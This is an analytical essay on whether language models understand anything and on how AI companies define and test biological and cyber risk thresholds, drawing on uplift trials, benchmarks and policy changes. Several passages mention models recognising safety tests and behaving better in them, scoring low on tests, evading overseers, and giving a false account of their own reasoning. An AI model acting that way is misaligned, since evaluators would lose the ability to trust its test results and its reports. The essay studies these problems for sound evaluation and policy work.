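Arguments about whether AI is dangerous often become arguments about whether it understands anything. Some people reason that if a language model only rearranges text it has read, it can hardly help anyone build a weapon. AI companies' thresholds for biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people, not on whether it understands. But people still argue about understanding when they have to decide what a high score on expert questions proves.

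### A room and an octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back, and the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

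Critics usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rule book and still understand no Chinese. Who is right hardly matters for a risk threshold. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone who passed in a request for dangerous instructions would get them.

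In 2020, Emily Bender, who later co-wrote *The Myth of AGI*, and Alexander Koller made an argument that does predict a difference in performance. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the words mean.

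They sent the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nonsense back. Any current chatbot gives sensible advice, but this is weaker evidence against their argument than it seems, because current models were trained on many texts about bears and the octopus had seen none. A fair test would use a problem that is new to the model.

In a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who reviewed the dispute in 2023, warned that models can succeed through shortcuts. A 2018 model called BERT came within three points of untrained people on a test of reasoning about arguments, mostly by relying on giveaway words such as "not". When researchers rebalanced the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

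The two camps therefore expect different things from unfamiliar problems. If a model relies on surface patterns, its performance should collapse when a problem stops resembling its training text, but it should fall much less if the model has learned something like the underlying concepts. Two results have weakened the sceptics' case. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar ARC games in fewer moves than most people need, and a stronger OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whose answer wasn't in any training data. But games and proofs give clear feedback, so these results don't show that the same model could diagnose a failed experiment from a beginner's confused description.

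### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers look for understanding in a model's internal workings. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a record of the board's current state inside the model, and when they altered that record, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. This is a modest kind of understanding under a functional definition.

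Anthropic researchers found something similar in 2025 when they studied how one of the company's models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first represented Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for Texas with the one for California, the answer became Sacramento. However, what a model says about its own understanding is poor evidence. When asked in the same study how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, although it had used a different method internally.

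Internal models of the world can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all of its routes were valid, but the map they implied contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%. This is a small-scale example of the failure sceptics predict, and it matters for laboratory help because beginners repeatedly have to work around problems.

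Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, uses understanding to illustrate an alternative to both analysing concepts and engineering better ones. He treats understanding as a "travelling concept", one that changes as people use it in new settings. His view is pluralist but not relativist, so standards can differ between settings without all being equally good. A child may show that she understands a joke by laughing at the right moment, while an engineer shows that he understands a bridge by predicting where it will crack. Neither standard applies unchanged to a language model. If Stokhof is right, it would be a mistake to wait for a single verdict on whether models understand.

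### "It doesn't understand, so it can't be dangerous"

This inference assumes that a system must understand something before it can help people do harm with it. That assumption is false, since a printed manual can help people do harm without understanding anything. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute used the DNA model Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the designs worked. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, uses the case to illustrate the gap between producing a working design and understanding why it works. A regulator would have to worry about a working design for something harmful whether or not the model understood it. The user can also supply whatever understanding the model lacks.

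A weaker version of the inference is more plausible. A model that doesn't understand its subject may give unreliable advice, and a beginner who can't tell good advice from bad may get stuck. This is a claim about how much the model helps, so researchers can test it. It is much less reassuring about experts, who can spot the mistakes.

### What counts as help

Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar threshold, which covers meaningful help to novices beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. Both thresholds are defined by capability, so a giant table of stored answers would cross either one if it gave people the same help.

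The disputed words are now "basic" and "significantly". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to define them for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and *uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The researchers measure uplift against what people can do with public tools such as a search engine. In the biological part of the study, non-experts had to have passed at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the subject. A biology graduate therefore has a basic background by Anthropic's example but was too expert for Amazon's study.

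*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A study that excludes graduates could miss the people a model helps most, and so reach a different verdict from one that includes them.

Gupta and colleagues also show that results depend on what testers measure. Participants wrote plans with or without an unreleased model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, some model-assisted plans across the domains contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The model could therefore have met a threshold worded as "gives expert-level instructions" in several domains,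 but it met one worded as "materially improves on public tools" only in the radiological domain.

### From expert questions to the laboratory

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed about once in 32 tries. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen for their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

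Until then, companies could argue that a model was low-risk because it did worse than experts on such tests. METR (2026) points out that this argument no longer works for most biology benchmarks. But beating experts on questions doesn't show that a model can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. Experts write the test questions, so the relevant facts and the right technical terms are already in them, whereas a beginner may not know which facts matter.

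Tests built from figures chosen for scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday results. To address this, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. These tasks are closer to real work, but they still measure the AI agent and not a person using it.

The largest trial of people doing laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that modelled skills relevant to making biological weapons.

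Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly every procedure. When the researchers later pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

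The trial is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggested that beginners mainly lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by watching and practising. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans complicated this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which used the original chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked,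 and 12 of those then succeeded in the lab. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

So the models had often given wrong advice on the kind of reasoning they should have been good at, which in 2025 supported those who doubted their understanding. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written requests. Reassurance based on a model's errors no longer holds once those errors are fixed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn biosecurity specialists against relying too heavily on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

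Trials using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was only partly randomised, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large effect.

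The models working alone often beat the novices using them. This is a problem of *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best in testing. Hong's participants had four hours of training, but a determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, so METR cautions that trials may underestimate what people could eventually achieve.

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not establish the level of risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. It is reasonable to expect risk to rise less than uplift, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, but the forecasters' estimate rests on judgement rather than data about attacks.

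### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

Companies had to decide before any of these trials had results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, including filters that block a narrow range of dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic added the safeguards because, given the model's better test results, it "could not rule out the need" for them. In one of those tests, people planning with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but each group had at most ten members.

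OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the system as though it had crossed the threshold.

The two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose that the safeguards apply to any model that at least doubles novices' success, and that testers treat anything outside the 95% range as ruled out. (The doubling is invented, and so is the last row of the table.)

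| Trial | Estimated effect | 95% range | Safeguards if doubling cannot be ruled out | Safeguards if doubling has to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 | Yes | No |
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 | Yes | Yes |
| A much larger laboratory trial | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.7 | No | No |

The rules also give developers different incentives. A small or careless trial produces a wide range. Under "cannot rule out", the developer then has to apply the safeguards or run a better trial. If the danger has to be shown, a poor trial helps the developer avoid the safeguards.

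People can easily treat uplift that has not been shown as uplift that has been ruled out. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial with 20 participants and no statistically significant result. Reflection acknowledges that the estimates are uncertain but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A trial that small can fail to detect substantial uplift, so the result is much weaker support for this conclusion than for the claim that uplift was not shown.

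The trial also compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, to find out how much risk releasing Beam would add. This comparison is sensible if attackers can already use Kimi K3. But always comparing each new model with the previous one would be dangerous, because small increases add up. If each of five successive models helped people 15% more than the last, no single release would look important, but the fifth model would help them about twice as much as the original baseline.

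No test can exclude every possibility, so a company that uses a "cannot rule out" rule without saying how much doubt is enough could apply it to everything or to whatever it likes. Anthropic did show that the rule can have limits. It released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without the new safeguards because Sonnet 4's results were not close to the threshold, and it ruled out the need for a still stricter level of protection for Opus 4. The safeguards also have a drawback, which is that their filters sometimes block legitimate science.

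Anthropic at first described its decision as reversible and said it might return to the lighter safeguards if further study showed that they were enough. By July 2026 it had promised in its policy to keep protections at least as strong as the ones it had adopted, so a reassuring trial would no longer lead it to remove them.

Proof would often come too late in any case. METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. It proposes large trials about twice a year, with cheaper benchmarks in between, and advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. The schedule assumes that a company can tighten safeguards after release, but it can't do so once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

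### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a second biological threshold, for help with new kinds of weapon, and rewrote it on 26 May 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world |
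| How much harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The earlier wording is in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and the later wording is in version 3.4. The new threshold requires more help but less harm, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. A model that halved the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't replace the team's leading specialist, would probably have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new threshold.

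Under the new wording, "functionally substitute", the test is still what a team could accomplish with the model, regardless of what happens inside it. The wording is more exact than "significantly help" and identifies a plausible bottleneck, but it assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If speed, money or the number of attempts matters just as much, a model could make an attack considerably more likely without substituting for an expert.

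In its public log, Anthropic says that the update "revises" the threshold to match the danger better. Two days later, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company instead called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold", as quoted in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. Anthropic also says in the card that its past arguments for why its models had not crossed the old threshold would work for the new one.

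That is convincing for the amount of help, since a model that gives an expert team no significant help can't replace its best specialist. It is less convincing for the amount of harm, because a model that can't help with something far worse than COVID-19 might still be able to help with something about as bad. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

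Testing will be harder for this threshold than for the lower one. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much more difficult than trials with novices, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before. Expert trials would also need stricter oversight, since the research could produce dangerous knowledge.

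## Behavioural, functional and capability-based definitions compared

Anthropic has worded its novel-weapons threshold in two ways, "significantly help" and "functionally substitute". Both are capability-based, but they apply to different models, so choosing a kind of definition doesn't settle how to word it. The kind of definition does affect how often people will disagree about whether a model meets the threshold, and whether their disagreement concerns the harm.

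A threshold has to give early warning, produce the same result whoever applies it, be hard to game, keep working for new kinds of system, and correspond to the harm. These requirements differ from the criteria in Aguilera Briones's framework, which were meant for settling public claims about AGI.

| Job | Behavioural | Functional | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn early | Poor | Fair | Fair |
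| Same verdict from different judges | Good, with a fixed test | Poor | Fair |
| Resist gaming | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Survive new kinds of system | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Track the harm | Poor | Good for a few harms | Good for most harms |

A count of training computation gives earlier warning than any of the three definitions. Behavioural definitions provide the least warning, as the sudden jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between May and September 2026 showed. A functional definition could in principle do better, since a model might begin to distinguish tests from real work well before it used that ability to evade anyone. But research on models' inner workings is too new to rely on for this. A capability-based threshold can give warning in time if it is set well below the dangerous level, or if duties begin when the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed it.

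Behavioural definitions produce the most agreement, because two laboratories that run the same version of a test with the same software should get nearly the same score. Functional definitions produce the least. The two banks' programs reject the same people but may not both "infer", and people disagree over whether a notebook counts as memory.

Capability-based definitions fall in between, even when quantified. METR's *time horizon*, for example, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the growth rate of these horizons barely changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. A measured horizon of 8 hours could then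 be as short as 3.5 hours or as long as 18. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, so the possible error equals about five months of progress.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule triggered by "ten times the previous model's horizon" would therefore require different amounts of progress depending on the previous model's horizon.

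Gaming a risk threshold usually means scoring low, because a developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason not to try very hard on the test. A developer that wants publicity trains its model for the test instead. Behavioural definitions are vulnerable to manipulation in both directions. Special preparation lifted a small system above GPT-6 Astra's standard score on the ARC games, and a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it. Internal processes are harder to fake than answers, but a developer can design around a named process, as a bank could by switching to logistic regression. Under a capability-based definition, a low score does not exempt a model if users could get more out of it, but somebody has to show that they could.

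Behavioural definitions have repeatedly failed when new kinds of system appeared. Winning at chess stopped being a sign of general ability once a narrow program could do it, and behavioural tests for pain in crabs don't work on language models trained on text about pain. A functional definition still applies when the mechanism changes, as long as the new mechanism plays the same role. However, it misses a system that causes the same harm in another way, such as a program that completes harmful projects by trial and error without planning ahead. A capability-based definition, such as "helps a novice make a weapon", covers a chatbot, a DNA model and a table of stored answers equally well.

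Behavioural definitions can be a poor guide to harm, since Deep Blue passed a famous behavioural test and was harmless. Functional definitions suit the few concerns about an internal process, such as a model working around its overseers or being able to suffer. Capability-based definitions suit most other concerns, but they leave out what a system tends to do and how many people would misuse it.

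Evaluators can combine the three definitions. A capability-based threshold still needs behavioural tests as evidence, and research on a model's inner workings can show that a test result is misleading.

### Once, or every time

Capability-based definitions are also ambiguous, because a system that "can" break into a network might succeed once in ten attempts or every time.

Company policies differ in how consistently a model must succeed to meet a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' wordings. Meta described a model able to "reliably" find and exploit security flaws in complex software. OpenAI's upper level applied if a model "can" find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. The AI company Magic asked whether a talented computer science student with three months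 and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. A model that succeeded in three attempts out of ten would arguably satisfy "can" and "substantial chance", but not "reliably".

A test of very easy questions shows how far apart these readings can be. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times. If a model answers correctly c times out of six, then

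chance that at least one of four tries is right = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

chance that all four tries are right = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model gets a question right in five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%. Any four of the six tries include a right answer, so the first formula gives 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no wrong answer, so the second gives 33%. The strictest score multiplies the second formula's results for the four variants, so all 16 answers must be right.

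| Model | One try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes clustered in a few questions. If they had been spread randomly across the questions, its score for being right every time would have been about 70%.

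Two officials who had all of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's answers could still disagree about whether it "can" answer such questions, because 98.8% and 18.6% both describe the same record. They could disagree because "can" is imprecise, which is easy to fix by stating a success rate. The scores don't indicate how well the model would perform dangerous tasks, since 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image.

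For misuse, one success may be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If each new attempt had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

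1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

while the chance of ten successes in a row would be about six in a million. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the first figure.

That argument holds only if a failed attempt does little to set the attacker back. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first attempt and block the way in. An attacker could still spread ten attempts over ten companies. Someone building a biological weapon may lose months with each failure, so reliability matters more to them than to a hacker. A first success is still a useful warning, because success may soon become routine. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

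AI agents need to be reliable to replace workers. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of an office's tasks. If one always fails at the same kind of task, a manager can give that work to somebody else, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate can't distinguish the two. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models have probably improved since. Employers should compare a model's errors with those their staff already make, rather than expect perfection, since people working alone got only about 91% of the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right.

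The difference also separates the two ways a model can cross Anthropic's research threshold. A model that replaced every researcher would have to be reliable, even at work that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations in November 2026, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. But a model can double the rate of progress while making many mistakes, if people or other programs can catch them with little effort.

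Higher levels of reliability are harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The 50% figure also combines uneven results across tasks. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A rule that required safeguards only after proof of 99% reliability would depend on evidence that nobody can yet produce.

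### What nobody tried to bring out

Testers can miss a capability if they fail to elicit it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on AI and hacking, treats a developer's test result as a lower bound, since someone with better software or more computing power may get more from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation used describes the test set-up rather than the model. It cites earlier METR research in which elicitation mattered more than the model version on some tasks.

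In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. It also failed a second simulation, aimed at industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. The later version completed that simulation too.

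An evaluation can reveal more of what a model can do if a person clears small obstacles for it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and most of the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. An automatic test might have recorded that lapse as a failure.

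But a single success in such an experiment shows only that the task is feasible. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that luck can matter more than real differences between agents when each has only a few attempts, so these experiments can't rank models. They are better suited to giving early warning than to deciding which of two competitors has extra duties.

A threshold also has to specify how hard testers should try. One company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) ties elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. That is the right comparison, but the review called for more detail about the resources the policy assumed. A rule could set a budget of, say, $100,000 and three months for a threshold about small criminal groups. Two testers would then be more likely to agree, though a richer attacker might still find something they missed.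 If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, testing has to be more thorough, because nobody can add controls later.

### Acting on a 5 per cent chance

Since better testing never removes all doubt, someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit, a missed crossing costs 20, and the safeguards would prevent that whole loss. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, acting is worthwhile when

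p × 20 > 1, or p > 5%

(The earlier formula for alarms counted the cost of acting only when the alarm was false. With these figures it would give 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, which is nearly the same.)

| Cost of safeguards | Cost of a missed crossing | Share of loss prevented | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | All | 5% |
| 1 | 100 | All | 1% |
| 4 | 20 | All | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | All | 4% |
| 1 | 20 | Half | 10% |

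Suppose two officials both think there is an 8% chance that a model gives novices dangerous help. One expects the harm from missing this danger to be 20 times the cost of safeguards, and wants safeguards now. The other expects it to be 10 times the cost, which raises the threshold for acting from 5% to 10%, and would wait. They agree about the model, so arguing further about whether it really understands biology wouldn't settle their disagreement. They need to discuss how bad an attack would be and what the safeguards would cost.

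This is a better argument to have, but it still needs a definition. If one official means "helps at all" and the other means "doubles the success rate", their probabilities refer to different events. The formula also doesn't say whose costs to count. A company pays for its safeguards, while the public would bear most of the damage from an attack. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, or 2 units, its own interests would favour acting only if the probability were above 50%. As Sarma and colleagues note, two people who accept the same forecast can also decide differently because they weigh security and innovation differently.

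Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a capability threshold by first deciding how much extra risk is acceptable. Regulators or companies would then trace the steps from a capability to the harm and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high.

With invented numbers, suppose a regulator accepts an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that someone carries out a catastrophic biological attack. Two groups try each year, and without the model each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the model multiplies that chance by u, the limit is

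2 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × (u − 1) = 1 ÷ 10,000, so u = 1.5

Safeguards should therefore begin once u, the factor by which the model multiplies a group's chance of success, exceeds 1.5. If each group's original chance was only 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to 6. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.42, with a range up to 2.62. If that is a rough guide to u, the model may or may not have crossed the first threshold, but it is well below the second. Whether safeguards are needed thus depends on the attackers' original chance of success, which no test of the model can measure.

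The main weakness of risk thresholds is that they depend on guesses, and there is also a temptation to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use outside assessors and ask different people to estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. Their caution about relying on risk estimates seems right, since a guess about attackers can move the threshold from 1.5 to 6. Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of each step and update the result when new evidence arrives. These networks still depend on people's guesses but make them easier to inspect.

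### Danger before general intelligence

A serious objection to studying these disputes is that dangerous abilities can arrive before AGI, however it is defined, so arguments about intelligence may hardly matter. Mythos Preview's simulated attack, the Hugging Face breach and the design of viruses with Evo 2 all happened without any agreement that AGI had arrived.

The objection is mostly right about the word "intelligence". None of the developer safety duties described so far depends on a finding that a system is AGI. The best-documented clause that did depend on such a finding allocated revenue and licences. Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers that don't require agreement about AGI, such as an AI system completing a multiweek software project alone.

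The argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore definitions. Another trigger suggested by Sarma and colleagues is that AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research, and people could argue about "substantially" as much as they have about "general". Generality still matters in law because the EU uses it to decide which models its duties apply to, and a dangerous specialised model could escape them. Beliefs about intelligence can also mislead people who don't write rules. For example, someone who thinks that a system without understanding can't help to build a weapon may see no reason to test whether it can.

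### Which part failed

We can sort the failures described so far by cause using the earlier thought experiment, in which two competent evaluators have a complete record of the system. A failure also counts as caused by the decider if the person in charge gave a misleading account of good evidence.

| Case | Would a complete record settle it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | No | Concept, then decider |
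| AGI in the draft defence act | No | Concept |
| Whether a loan-scoring program "infers" | No | Concept |
| Anthropic's "two years of progress into one" | No | Concept |
| Whether a model is sentient | Perhaps not | Concept |
| Computing threshold misses small distilled models | Yes | Measurement |
| Models recognise safety tests | Yes | Measurement |
| Too few people finish the 2025 laboratory trial | Yes | Measurement |
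| Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration run from 1.5 to 2.8 | Mostly | Measurement |
| Reflection infers safety from 20 participants | Yes | Measurement, then decider |
| Anthropic drops its entry-level research threshold | Probably | Decider |
| Anthropic tells the public "not yet by a factor of 2" | Yes | Decider |
| Anthropic calls its new weapons wording a clarification | Yes | Decider |

Some of these entries are debatable. The range for Anthropic's acceleration is mainly a measurement problem, but the policy also doesn't specify whose progress counts. Resolving questions about sentience may depend more on a better scientific theory than on a better term.

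Five of the thirteen failures came mainly from the concept. That count probably overstates the concept's share, because these cases came up through arguments about definitions. Only one of the five affected a company's threshold for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic fixed that wording in about two months. The other four concerned a commercial contract, a definition that Congress dropped, software for scoring loans and the moral status of models. Four of the five measurement failures bear directly on whether a powerful model is safe to use or release, and the fifth bears on how soon more powerful models will arrive.

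All three cases listed mainly under the decider involve Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that it judges its own models less reliably than its rivals judge theirs. In November it declared its research threshold met, although this was inconvenient for it. Outsiders know about the disputed decisions because Anthropic publishes its policy changes and lets METR criticise its reports. They would have had much less to dispute if it had kept its estimates private.
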